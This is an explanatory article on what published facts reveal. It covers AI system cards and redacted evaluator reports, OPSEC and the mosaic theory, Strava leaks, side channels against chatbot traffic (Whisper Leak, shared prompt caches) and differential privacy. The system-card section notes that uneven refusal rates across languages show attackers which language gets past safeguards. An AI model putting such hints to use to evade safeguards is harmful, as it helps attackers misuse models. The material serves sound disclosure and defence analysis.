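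Another approach is to test whether a model can guess a missing answer option. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) finds that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did this more often on existing benchmarks than on newly written ones. They sometimes succeeded on the new ones too, perhaps because the options followed a pattern. For example, a model given 10, 20 and 30 may guess 40 without having seen the question before.

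### What safety results can tell an adversary

Developers often publish a system card with a new model, which describes the model's abilities and the results of safety tests. Suppose a card reports that a model refuses 99 percent of requests for help with cyberattacks in English, but only 70 percent in Icelandic. An attacker now knows which language to try. If the card also reports that the model finds software flaws as well as an expert does, the attacker knows that getting past the safeguards is worth the effort.

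How much this helps attackers depends on what they could find out themselves. Anyone with access to the model can try several languages, so the first result mainly saves time. The second result may be more useful if the test was expensive or the model is not yet public.

Leaving out a result can also be informative. If a developer has reported the same test for every earlier model and omits it for a new one, readers may suspect that the new result was alarming. An omission reveals nothing about the result only if the developer would have left it out regardless of what it was.

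A statement that a result is below a threshold can limit what the number could be without showing how close it is to the threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That wording would fit a factor of 1.2 as well as one of 1.9. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models were low at the time, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

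The choice of which models to include can also hide a trend. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, apart from one jump, the scores of Anthropic's public models could fit a steady rate of progress. The scores no longer fit a steady rate when the unreleased models are added, and including the newest of them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9.

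### What developers withhold from evaluators' reports

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company withholds some safety information because it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. It instead lets outside evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. In October 2026 it gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

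A developer can redact non-public information from an outside evaluation. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The terms allowed METR to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

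Readers still drew conclusions from the redactions. Mowshowitz noticed that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, and thought METR was implying that the private case for acceleration was stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Under earlier terms, Anthropic could veto a METR review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company redacted nothing from their review. They based it only on an internal report, whereas a later team of evaluators saw far more confidential material. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a company's openness, because reviews by evaluators with more access also give the company more to redact.

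In November 2026, OpenAI announced its own agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

A short description of each redaction helps readers judge how much they are missing. For example, Lucas Sato of METR listed what the organisation had left out of its public evaluation of GPT-5, including details of a checklist of assurances and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato added that none of the redactions affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) has a similar statement for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the four companies it covers.

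### The case for disclosure

Withholding evidence also hinders work on safety. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of measuring whether humans could lose control of AI is still immature, so auditors have no settled methods to apply. Researchers also cannot develop safety standards from judgements whose basis they cannot see. On this view, a trusted evaluator with full access does not replace public evidence.

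Outside review has already exposed weaknesses in a company's reasoning. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought that a survey about the use of Anthropic's models provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. Readers who saw only the report's conclusion could not have found these flaws. Contamination is also easier to find when outsiders can run the tests themselves, as in the study of ERNIE.

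Disclosure also helps people protect themselves. A business that knows a model is easier to manipulate in Icelandic can add its own checks or choose another model, and the developer has more reason to fix the problem.

These arguments are stronger for some details than for others. A prompt that defeats a safeguard is very useful to an attacker, while most readers need only the success rate and how the developer measured it. A developer can sometimes fix the weakness first and publish the prompt later. With evidence about the speed of AI research, it is harder to separate what is safe to publish from what is sensitive, because the experiments that would convince a sceptic may also show a competitor what works. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should obtain the full METR report, which would let more people scrutinise it without giving the details to every rival. But publishing a headline estimate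 such as 1.97, with its uncertainty, would reveal little about how to achieve the speed-up, and would show much more clearly than "not yet by a factor of 2" how close the company was to its threshold.

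## What can outsiders learn about a deployment from facts that look harmless one by one?

A company can redact its safety reports and still reveal its plans through job adverts, customer announcements and the speed of its servers. Someone who combines these clues may be able to work out the plans, even if no single clue discloses them. During the Vietnam War, the US military developed a method for finding such clues, called operations security (OPSEC). GAO's *Information Environment* (2025), a report by the office that audits US federal agencies for Congress, defines OPSEC as an activity that "identifies and controls critical information and indicators" of what friendly forces are doing. An indicator is an observable fact or action that helps someone infer a secret.

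### How a study of air raids led to OPSEC

In 1966, US commanders suspected that North Vietnam was getting advance warning of American air raids. A team code-named Purple Dragon followed missions from planning to landing to find out what an enemy could observe at each stage. One possible source of warning was the flight plans for B-52 raids. Hours before a raid, the Air Force told air traffic controllers in the region when and where the bombers would fly, to keep other aircraft out of the way. The controllers passed this on through channels that an enemy could monitor. The targets stayed secret, but the reserved airspace indicated that a raid was coming.

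In 1988 President Reagan ordered federal agencies with classified or sensitive work to set up OPSEC programmes. The order described five steps:

1. Identify the critical information, meaning the facts an adversary would need in order to do harm.
2. Analyse the threat: who wants those facts, how they collect information, and what they already know.
3. Analyse the vulnerabilities by looking for indicators that the adversary can observe.
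4. Assess the risk by weighing the likelihood and harm of a leak against the cost of preventing it.
5. Apply countermeasures, such as hiding an indicator or making it ambiguous.

In the bombers' case, the critical information was the time and place of the raid. A commander could have made the indicator less useful by reserving airspace later or reserving more than the mission needed.

In its early decades, operations security (OPSEC) training mostly taught people to watch what they said. *Air Force Operations Security in the Twenty-first Century* (D'Amore, 2022) argues that this no longer works, because phones and other devices record people's movements even when they say nothing. D'Amore compares the problem to watching a flock of birds. An observer who sees enough of the birds can tell where the flock is heading, and hiding one bird makes little difference.

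GAO illustrated the danger with an invented scenario about an aircraft carrier, based on kinds of information its investigators had found online. A news article announces the ship's deployment and crew size. Navy press releases confirm that it has reached or left scheduled ports, and tracking websites give its coordinates. Sailors' relatives post photographs of their visits. An adversary could combine the press releases with the tracking data to project the ship's route, and use the relatives' posts to find sailors' families. Defence officials called GAO's scenarios realistic, though GAO did not show that anyone had carried out this one.

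GAO also examined ten parts of the Department of Defense, including all five military services. Nine did not consistently train staff on the risks of public digital information across all relevant security areas. Eight had not assessed the threat across all required areas, and most had looked only at OPSEC, not at areas such as the protection of personnel and their families. The department accepted 11 of GAO's 12 recommendations and partly accepted the other.

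### Keeping harmless items secret

Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, US officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an additional connection that meets the standard for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal. For example, if 40 air bases can each safely publish how many of their tanker aircraft are fit to fly, a table of all 40 figures might still show that the country could not refuel a long-range bombing campaign.

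But classifying the table does little good if all 40 bases publish their figures, because an outsider can make the same table. To prevent this, the government has to withhold some of the harmless figures too. The argument for doing so, known as the mosaic theory, is that an adversary may already have most of the relevant information, and an item that means nothing to the official releasing it could supply what is missing.

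Agencies use this argument to refuse requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to see federal records, with some exceptions. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the Justice Department refused to name hundreds of people it had detained, partly because a full list might show terrorist groups how the investigation was going. A federal appeals court accepted this reasoning in 2003.

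The legal scholar David Pozen criticised such uses of the theory in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2005. He accepted that the theory was essentially valid, but objected that agencies applied it in ways nobody could disprove. An agency can say of almost any record that some adversary might hold the matching pieces, and a judge cannot show that none does. An agency could therefore use the same argument to hide something merely embarrassing. Pozen wanted judges to examine these claims more closely instead of deferring to the agencies.

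An agency could answer much of this criticism by telling the judge which secret is at risk, which other items an adversary would need, and how the inference would work. Sometimes it can also test whether the inference works. The Census Bureau rebuilt individual records from its own tables, and Anthropic hired auditors, who linked a cluster of Claude conversations to an open-source software project. If testers fail to make the inference, the item may still be unsafe to release, because an adversary may know more than they do. But if an agency cannot even describe the inference, a judge has little reason to accept that the secret is at risk.

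### What Strava exposed in 2018 and 2026

Strava is an app for recording and sharing exercise such as runs and bike rides. According to DFRLab's *Data and Defense*, the company released a global heat map of its users' activity in November 2017, but nobody pointed out the security risk until the following January. Cycling Weekly's *Strava's global heatmap highlights locations of sensitive military bases through personnel's activities* explains that the map combined a billion activities. Each appeared as a line, and routes that people used repeatedly were brighter.

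*How a Fitness Tracking App Exposed U.S. Military Secrets* (Meyer, 2018) describes how Nathan Ruser, an Australian conflict analyst, noticed that US bases in war zones stood out on the app's map of user activity. In North America and Europe, many users' lines blurred together, but in places such as Somalia, few people other than soldiers and aid workers were likely to wear fitness trackers, so a bright loop in an otherwise dark area was probably a base. The map also showed routes that troops used outside the bases.

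Reports disagree about whether any of the bases had been secret. Slayton (2026), in *US bases, troops are once again being exposed by Strava*, says the map revealed a previously unknown American base in Niger. The Australian broadcaster SBS reported in 2018 that every base on the map was already public knowledge, but that it showed which routes personnel used and how often. Those patterns could help someone plan an ambush even if the base was well known.

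Strava replied that the map was an "aggregated and anonymized" view that left out activities users had marked as private. This did not address the problem Ruser had found, because an attacker did not need to identify any runner. A minimum group size would have removed the paths of lone joggers, but not a perimeter road where hundreds of soldiers ran. Removing any one soldier's runs would have left the map almost unchanged. The secret belonged to the military as an organisation, much as the share of patients with HIV belonged to the hospital in the earlier example.

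The exposures that journalists reported in 2026 came from individual public posts instead of an aggregate map. In March, Business Today's *How fitness tracking app Strava gave up location of sensitive aircraft carrier* (2026) reported that a single 36-minute workout had revealed the position of the French aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle. In August, as Slayton reports, Sky News found that more than 1,300 Strava users had logged workouts at US military sites in and around the Middle East. The Department of Defense had restricted location features on work and personal devices after the 2018 scandal, but many people evidently kept using them. Strava said it expected people in sensitive jobs to use its privacy controls.

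Some users may also have posted fake records to expose other people's. The Global Investigative Journalism Network describes a suspicious account called "Kevin D" that appeared to log 60 runs at 30 Israeli military bases within four days in 2024. By posting a fake run at a base, the account's owner could see the routes and profiles of people who had really exercised there, unless they had chosen the strictest privacy settings.

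### What is known about Iran's use of such data

Iran went to war with the United States in February 2026 and struck many of the sites in Sky News's count. The strikes alone don't show that Iran used Strava, because the large US bases in the region had been publicly known for years. The most troubling case is Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan, where Slayton writes that troops stopped posting runs in March and resumed in April, mostly around their barracks. In July an attack on the base's housing killed three soldiers.

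But Iran could have located the housing in other ways. *How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran* (Vandermeersch, 2026) found that Google Maps labelled facilities at four of the bases, including accommodation, gyms and fuel points. At Camp Buehring in Kuwait, it marked a headquarters building and a gym that Iranian strikes destroyed, and users' reviews indicated when the gym was busiest. Experts told Vandermeersch that such details could have helped Iran choose targets, but that it had other sources of intelligence. Those reportedly included Russian satellite images. When several sources identify the same building, a strike on it does not show which source the attacker used.

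The evidence about other kinds of location data is firmer. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, said it had received "multiple threat reports" of adversaries using commercial location data to target or watch its personnel. This data comes from data brokers and from companies that track phones for advertising. GAO cites a Duke University team that bought personal details of service members for as little as 12.5 cents each. Central Command did not name the adversary, but Sherman (2026) infers in *Iran War Shows Adversaries Can Exploit Big Data, Too* that it was probably Iran.

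In July, the Financial Times' *US military smartphones targeted through roaming and ad tech* (2026) described repeated attempts to locate US personnel's phones through mobile networks in the region, before the Iran war and in its early days. Iran International's summary of that article, *US personnel faced phone-tracking campaign during Iran war* (2026), says a technical fingerprint could link some of the blocked attempts to an Iranian mobile operator. It also cites a US official who said there was no evidence that data tracking had played a significant role in the attacks.

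The Los Angeles Times went further in November, according to *How Iran may have used fitness apps, social media & online ads* (2026), a forum post about its report. The newspaper reportedly cited security experts and the US military as saying that Iran had learned the routines of US bases from fitness apps, social media and online ads, then combined this information with satellite images to pick targets. Iran probably collected such data, but the link between a Strava post and any particular strike is still only a suspicion.

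### Clues in encrypted replies and response times

People who use AI services also reveal information through their network traffic. A chatbot usually sends its reply a few words at a time, in small packets of data. Encryption hides the words, but not the size of each packet or the time between packets. In November 2025, Microsoft researchers described an attack called Whisper Leak that uses these sizes and timings to guess a conversation's topic. The attacker could be an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network.

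The researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and collected more than 11,000 unrelated questions. They sent all the questions to 28 language models, recorded the encrypted traffic, and trained classifiers to recognise the replies about money laundering. For many of the models, the classifiers distinguished these replies from the others almost perfectly.

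In real traffic, a given topic would be much rarer, so false alarms could outnumber correct finds. The researchers estimated that, for many models, even with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering, an attacker could set the threshold high enough to avoid false alarms and still catch at least 5 percent of the money laundering conversations. That would be enough for a government to find some of the people asking about a banned subject. But the attacker has to choose the topic in advance and train on traffic from the same model.

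Packet sizes could also reveal sensitive facts about an organisation. Someone watching a company's network might use them to detect a burst of AI conversations about bankruptcy law. Several providers, including OpenAI and Microsoft, have since changed their services to disguise packet sizes.

Response times can reveal what other customers are sending. To save computing power, many providers store some of the work of processing a prompt in a cache and reuse it when another prompt starts with the same text, so the second reply begins sooner. If customers share a cache, an unusually fast reply suggests that someone else recently sent the same text.

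Researchers at Stanford University tested whether providers shared prompt caches across customers by sending prompts from one account, repeating them from another, and comparing the delays with those for new prompts. In 2025 they reported that seven providers, including OpenAI, did. To learn another customer's prompt, an attacker would still have to guess its text, which might work for a standard form with one blank but hardly for a long private prompt. The researchers did not extract any real customer's prompt, and several providers changed their caches after a warning.

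The delays also suggested that an OpenAI model that converts text into lists of numbers processes each token without using the ones after it, a detail OpenAI had not disclosed. The model responded faster even when only the beginning of a prompt matched an earlier one. In designs where the processing of each token also depends on later tokens, a new ending would change the results for the beginning, so the stored results could not be reused.

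### Customer lists and refused names

At its developer conference in October 2025, OpenAI honoured customers that had passed milestones of up to a trillion tokens, and a list of 30 names said to be in the top group soon circulated online. A rival can use such a milestone to roughly estimate a customer's spending. If the average price were $1 per million tokens, a trillion tokens would cost $1 million. Rivals can also use the list to choose which companies to approach with a better offer. If they also had monthly usage totals, the list could help them work out which customer had left when usage fell.

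Leaving a customer's name out of a disclosure does not always stop readers from guessing who it is. US accounting rules require listed companies to disclose when one customer provides at least 10 percent of revenue, but not to name the customer. The chipmaker Nvidia reported that "Customer A" accounted for 23 percent of its revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2025, or almost $11 billion. Few companies spend that much on AI chips, so readers guessed that it was one of the largest cloud providers. But Nvidia also sells to firms that build servers for others, so its largest direct customer may not be the company that uses the chips.

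A chatbot's refusals can also point to events that its owner has not announced. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT broke off with an error whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". They then found a few other names that caused the same error. One belonged to an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely said he had been to prison, and another to a law professor whom it had falsely linked to a sexual harassment claim. The abrupt errors suggested that a separate filter was stopping the replies, and the names suggested that OpenAI had added people who had complained.

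This inference was reasonable for the mayor but failed for "David Mayer", the name that had started the search. Some users decided the name referred to David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family, but he said he had made no such request. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake.

A company can reveal an unannounced product by stopping its customer-service chatbot from discussing it. If the chatbot will discuss every rumoured product except one, customers will suspect that this one is real. The company can avoid this only if the chatbot also refuses to discuss rumoured products that do not exist.

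### Protecting the ideas behind a model

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, considers how developers could protect the techniques and know-how that make their models better. Unlike a model's weights, which fill many disks, an important idea can be short enough to explain in a few sentences at a party.

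How hard an idea is to protect depends partly on its "observability", or how much outsiders can learn about it from the product. Outsiders may be able to infer part of a model's architecture from its benchmark results, its outputs and the time it takes to reply. One attack, for example, recovered the width of OpenAI's models from their output scores. Secrecy inside a company does little to protect an idea that every customer can see in use. Rivals easily noticed the idea of a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, whereas a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace.

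The study lists 44 ways an adversary might obtain these ideas, most of them forms of theft such as hacking and bribery. Elicitation is more relevant to facts that look harmless. For example, a stranger at a conference might draw a researcher into a friendly technical conversation, and the researcher might answer several questions without realising that any of the details is sensitive. The 20 experts who took part in the study consistently rated such human methods among their top concerns, though their ratings are informed judgements rather than counts of actual leaks.

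Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable adversary than the last. Level 2 is aimed at a professional hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000. It includes operational security training, sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it, and limiting what a model's interfaces reveal. Level 4 is aimed at a state-backed operation with about 100 specialists, a year and $10 million. At this level the company also reviews what employees publish, restricts their travel, and plants false information to trace leaks.

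The experts largely agreed about the lower levels. At the higher ones, both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be burdensome, but they disagreed about whether the protection justified the burden. The study doesn't specify which ideas a company should keep secret, so each company has to do that part of the OPSEC process itself. If a company identifies those ideas only vaguely, its publication reviewers will face the problem Pozen described, because almost any paper might help a competitor somehow, including one about a safety problem the public ought to know about.

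### Taking a usage report through the five steps

Suppose an AI company publishes a monthly report of how many requests it receives from each region and sector. In May, a Nordic defence ministry starts testing the company's model before deciding whether to buy it. The draft report contains these figures, in millions of requests:

| Nordic countries | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 2.0 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
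| Health | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| All other sectors | 14.9 | 15.2 | 15.3 |

The critical information is that the ministry is testing this model. A competitor that learned this could make a rival offer, and a foreign intelligence service could start looking for weaknesses in the model. Both have the earlier usage reports and can read the ministry's job adverts and contract notices.

The indicator in this report is the jump of 3.5 million government requests. A minimum group size would not hide it, because the row might cover 60 customers. Random noise just large enough to hide one request would not hide it either. If the company published daily figures and the extra requests disappeared on May 17, Norway's national day, readers could also guess the country.

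To assess the risk, the company can estimate how far each clue would move a competitor who starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that the ministry is testing the model. Those are odds of 1 to 9. If a clue is five times as likely when the ministry is testing the model as when it is not, the odds become 5 to 9, or 36 percent. The strengths in this table are invented:

| Clue | Times as likely if the ministry is testing the model | Competitor's estimate |
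|---|---|---|
| Jump in government requests | 5 | 36% |
| Contract notice for an unnamed AI supplier | 4 | 31% |
| Job advert asking for experience with this model | 3 | 25% |
| All three | 60 | 87% |

No single clue makes the test more likely than not, but together they make it very likely. Multiplying their strengths is correct only if the clues are independent. If the ministry always advertises for staff when it publishes a contract notice, and always lists the same AI models, the advert adds no information and the estimate is 69 percent. Someone who counts related clues separately will exaggerate the danger, which is another reason to ask how a mosaic claim was reached.

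The simplest countermeasure is to combine the Nordic countries with the rest of Europe. If government requests across Europe usually rise or fall by 5 million a month, an extra 3.5 million won't stand out. But the company should have chosen its categories before the ministry arrived. If the Nordic rows disappear in May, regular readers will wonder why. They may also be able to recover the missing figures by subtraction if the company still publishes a Nordic total elsewhere.

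The company could instead delay publishing the May figures until the ministry announces its decision. If the competitor doesn't see the jump in requests, its estimate falls from 87 to 57 percent. To lower it further, the company would have to ask the ministry to reword its job advert.

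## Which protections work, and what do they cost?

A publisher who finds that a table could expose somebody can hide part of it, make it less precise or alter it. Suppose a health agency wants to publish how many people have diabetes in three towns: 41 in Ashby, 27 in Brook and 3 in Corley, or 71 in all. The table below shows six common methods applied to these invented counts. *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* (Desfontaines, 2026) briefly defines most of them.

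| Method | What the agency publishes | What an attacker can still do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | 41, blank, blank, total 71 | Work out that the blanks add up to 30 | Brook's harmless figure goes too |
| Rounding to the nearest 5 | 40, 25, 5 | Notice when one new patient tips a count from 0 to 5 | Small counts lose most of their meaning |
| Coarser categories | 41 for Ashby, 30 for the other two | Subtract, if another table covers Brook alone | No figure for either small town |
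| Sampling one person in ten | Estimates such as 50, 20, 0 | Learn about someone who is known to be in the sample | Ashby's estimate is typically off by 19 |
| Swapping records between towns | 42, 27, 2 | Rely on the records that did not move | Errors that users cannot measure |
| Random noise | 42.3, 26.1, 3.9 | Average the noise away, if the agency keeps answering | Every count is slightly wrong |

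Suppression needs two blanks because a reader could otherwise find a single hidden count by subtracting 41 and 27 from 71. In a large table with row and column totals, hiding one small cell can force the agency to hide several harmless ones. Rounding fails when a change moves a count across a rounding boundary. If Corley has two patients and a third moves in, the published figure jumps from 0 to 5, and a neighbour who knows who moved in learns that person's diagnosis. In the 2010 census, swapping left most records where they were, which is one reason the Census Bureau could rebuild so many of them.

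### Adding noise to a count of 41

Random noise is the only one of the six that the publisher can tune to a stated level of protection for every person. The usual way to do this for a count is the Laplace mechanism, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006). It starts from the statistic's sensitivity, Δ, which is the most that one record can change it. For a count, Δ is 1. The publisher then adds a random number *x*, drawn with probability density

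(ε ÷ 2Δ) × e^(−ε|*x*| ÷ Δ).

Values of *x* near zero are the most likely, and positive and negative values are equally likely. The standard deviation is 1.41 × Δ ÷ ε. For Ashby at ε = 1, the published number is within 1 of the true value of 41 about 63 percent of the time, and within 3 about 95 percent of the time.

If the result is 42.3 and the count is 41, the noise was 1.3, which has a density of ½e^(−1.3), or 0.136. Without one of the patients, the count would be 40 and the noise would have to be 2.3, which has a density of 0.050. The result is therefore 2.7 times as likely with the patient as without. That ratio is e¹, the maximum that ε = 1 allows for any result.

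At ε = 0.1 the noise has a standard deviation of 14, which makes a count of 41 nearly useless but hardly affects a count of 41,000. Sums need more noise than counts because one record can change them more. The firm with 20 staff could cap salaries at 100,000 and add noise to its payroll at ε = 1. The average salary would typically be off by about 7,000, and subtracting April's payroll from March's would reveal almost nothing about the person who left. A firm with 20,000 staff would get the same protection with an error of about 7.

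### Averaging and the privacy budget

If the agency answers the same question 100 times with fresh noise, an attacker can average the answers. The errors partly cancel, and the standard deviation falls from 1.41 to 0.14 (1.41 ÷ √100). Rounding the average to the nearest whole number gives 41 almost every time.

A privacy budget prevents this. The publisher sets a total ε for everything it will ever release from the data, and each answer uses up part of it. A hundred answers at ε = 1 each would use 100. If the total is 1, each of the hundred gets 0.01 and has noise with a standard deviation of 141. Their average is still off by about 14, ten times as much as one answer using the whole budget, so the attacker gains nothing by asking again.

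Storing the first noisy answer and repeating it would also stop the simplest version of the attack. But an attacker can ask for the number of men and the number of women, or for patients above and below 50, and add each pair to get new estimates of the same total. So the budget has to cover every question that depends on the same records. The ε values for questions about different people don't add up. Each patient lives in only one town, so the agency can release all three towns' counts at ε = 1 each for a total of 1.

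### Why a 60 percent share stays visible

Differential privacy for one record gives weaker protection to a group. If two datasets differ in *k* records, an attacker who gets from one to the other a record at a time multiplies the limit by e^ε at each step, so

Pr[*K*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^(*k*ε) × Pr[*K*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

This may be acceptable for a couple or a family of four, but not for a fact about the whole dataset. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients, 600 of them women, and publishes that number at ε = 1. The noise is about 1.4 people, so everyone can see that the share of women is close to 60 percent. To make it look like 50 percent, the clinic would have to change 100 records, and the limit for a group of 100 is e^100, which is far too large to hide the difference.

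The clinic could instead require a factor of e¹ for the whole group. Each record then gets ε = 0.01, and the noise grows to 141 people, or 14 percentage points. That would hide the difference between 50 and 60 percent but ruin the statistic. More data would not help, because the noise has to be about as large as the difference the clinic wants to hide. With a million patients, a change of 10 points involves 100,000 records, and hiding it again takes 14 points of noise.

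### Definitions made for secrets about a dataset

Researchers have therefore proposed guarantees that protect a chosen property of the data while allowing other statistics to stay accurate. *Attribute Privacy* (Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings, 2020) gives the example of a hospital that wants to publish recovery times but hide its mortality rate. The paper's definition requires any output to be about equally likely whichever of two values the sensitive property has. The property can belong to the dataset itself or to the population it came from. The data owner has to specify how the property relates to the published statistic in order to work out how much noise to add. Little noise is enough if the two are unrelated, but the hospital may need a lot.

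Distribution privacy makes the comparison between two possible sources of the data. If θ and θ′ are two distributions that an attacker should not be able to tell apart, then

Pr[output ∈ *S* | data from θ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[output ∈ *S* | data from θ′] + δ,

where δ is a small allowance for results that break the limit. This is nearly the same game that Suri and Evans used to define property inference, with a bound on how well the attacker can play. Chen and Ohrimenko (2023), in *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms*, tested two methods of this kind against a property inference attack. Both made the attack less effective, and the released statistics were much more useful than with the group version of differential privacy.

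*Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing* (Lin, Wang, Sekar and Fanti, 2023) measures privacy by the probability that the best possible attacker guesses the secret to within a set tolerance, rather than by ε. Its main method moves the secret to the middle of a range. For instance, a firm whose customers have an average income between 40,000 and 50,000 could shift every income by the same amount to make the average 45,000. If the true average is 47,000, the firm subtracts 2,000 from every income before sharing the data. An attacker who knows the method and considers all averages in that range equally likely has a 20 percent chance of guessing the true average to within 1,000. The spread of incomes stays the same, but every figure may be off by up to 5,000. On real datasets, this kind of method gave more privacy for the same distortion than the alternatives Lin and colleagues compared it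 with.

All three definitions require assumptions that differential privacy does not. The owner must name the secret in advance and describe what the attacker might believe about the data. If the attacker knows of a relationship the owner left out, such as one between income and postcode, the guarantee may not hold. These guarantees also generally don't add up across releases the way ε does, which makes it hard to keep a privacy budget. If the secret is the very statistic readers want, the owner cannot both hide it and publish it under any definition, so these methods are best suited to secrets that are incidental to the release. They were also tested on tables and fairly small models, so the results are weak evidence about chatbots. For a chatbot, training the model to hide a share, as Huang and colleagues did, is more practical but less certain to work.

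### What private training costs a language model

Developers can apply differential privacy to a model by changing each training step. The software calculates how each example in the batch would change the model's parameters, shrinks any change that exceeds a set size, sums the changes, and adds random noise to the total. The noise doesn't grow with the number of examples, so developers use very large batches to make it small relative to the total. These batches take much more computing power.

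In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way from the start. Its guarantee of ε = 2, with a δ of about one in 9 billion, covers sequences of 1,024 tokens. Google gave the model the first 50 tokens of passages from the training data and found no sign that it could continue them from memory.

VaultGemma was considerably less accurate than Gemma 3, Google's ordinary model of the same size. It answered 11 percent of the questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 40 percent for Gemma 3. On PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects, it scored 68 percent against 74. The two models also differ in other ways, so privacy may not explain the whole gap. But privacy protection ought to reduce accuracy most on rare facts, because a fact that appears in only a few sequences is, for training purposes, much like a private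 detail. Google judged VaultGemma roughly comparable to ordinary models from five years earlier.

As with Urania, the strength of the guarantee depends on the unit it protects, which here is a single sequence. An email address that appears in one sequence can change the odds of any result by a factor of at most 7.4. If it appears in ten, the limit rises to e^20, or nearly 500 million. A person whose name appears on many web pages therefore gets almost no formal protection.

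A hospital that wants a private chatbot can lose less accuracy by starting from a model trained on public text and adding noise only while fine-tuning on patient records, rather than training with noise from scratch. Yu, Naik and colleagues (2021) tested this approach in *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, their model reached 87.8 percent accuracy at ε = 6.7, compared with 90.2 percent without privacy. The guarantee doesn't cover anything the model learned before fine-tuning, and it is loose even for the fine-tuning data, since at ε = 6.7 one record could change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to about 800.

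### The US order against statistical noise

On June 4, 2026, the US Commerce Department prohibited its two statistical agencies, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, from using noise infusion, which its order defines as adding random values to entries in a dataset. The order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), makes coarsening, such as rounding, grouping and ranges, the preferred method for every product. It permits suppression only "as a last resort", when the law rules out coarsening or coarsening would substantially defeat the product's accuracy or usability. By its terms, the order does not override any law, so the agencies must still keep individual answers confidential.

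The order names no particular techniques. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that the Census Bureau's leaders take it to ban swapping, most synthetic data and differential privacy, but to permit random sampling and probabilistic rounding. In probabilistic rounding, chance decides whether a number goes up or down. Ashby's 41 would become 40 four times in five, and 45 once in five. The typical error is 2, compared with 1.4 for Laplace noise at ε = 1, a form of differential privacy and so banned under that reading. Rounding also gives weaker protection. A count of 40 would always stay at 40, so a published 45 proves that the true count was above 40.

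The department argues that noise makes people trust its statistics less. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) refers to concerns that noise made statistics "less accurate and less trustworthy", and calls accurate information the top priority. A department spokesperson told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in its products, but did not respond when NPR asked for examples, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). Bureau officials also said at a statistics conference in August that noise is hard to explain to users.

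There is a reasonable argument for this. A table that gives Ashby "40 to 44" patients is imprecise but true, while one that gives 42.3 is false and will mislead a reader who misses the footnote. The Data Foundation, a Washington non-profit, regards the order as partly a legitimate policy choice about acceptable risk, but stresses that the methods determine what a policy can achieve.

### The objections of Dwork and colleagues

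Seven researchers, including Dwork and John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, replied in June. In Dwork and colleagues' *An American privacy emergency* (2026), they argue that the order sends the agencies back to techniques from the early 1970s and will mean less useful statistics, weaker protection or both. They illustrate this with two small towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. An agency that never publishes a figure for fewer than two businesses can still reveal all four. With invented numbers of employees, it might publish:

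- 17 in beer-related businesses in North Bend
- 28 in beer-related businesses in South Bend
- 20 in breweries across both towns
- 32 in publicly owned companies, which are the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler

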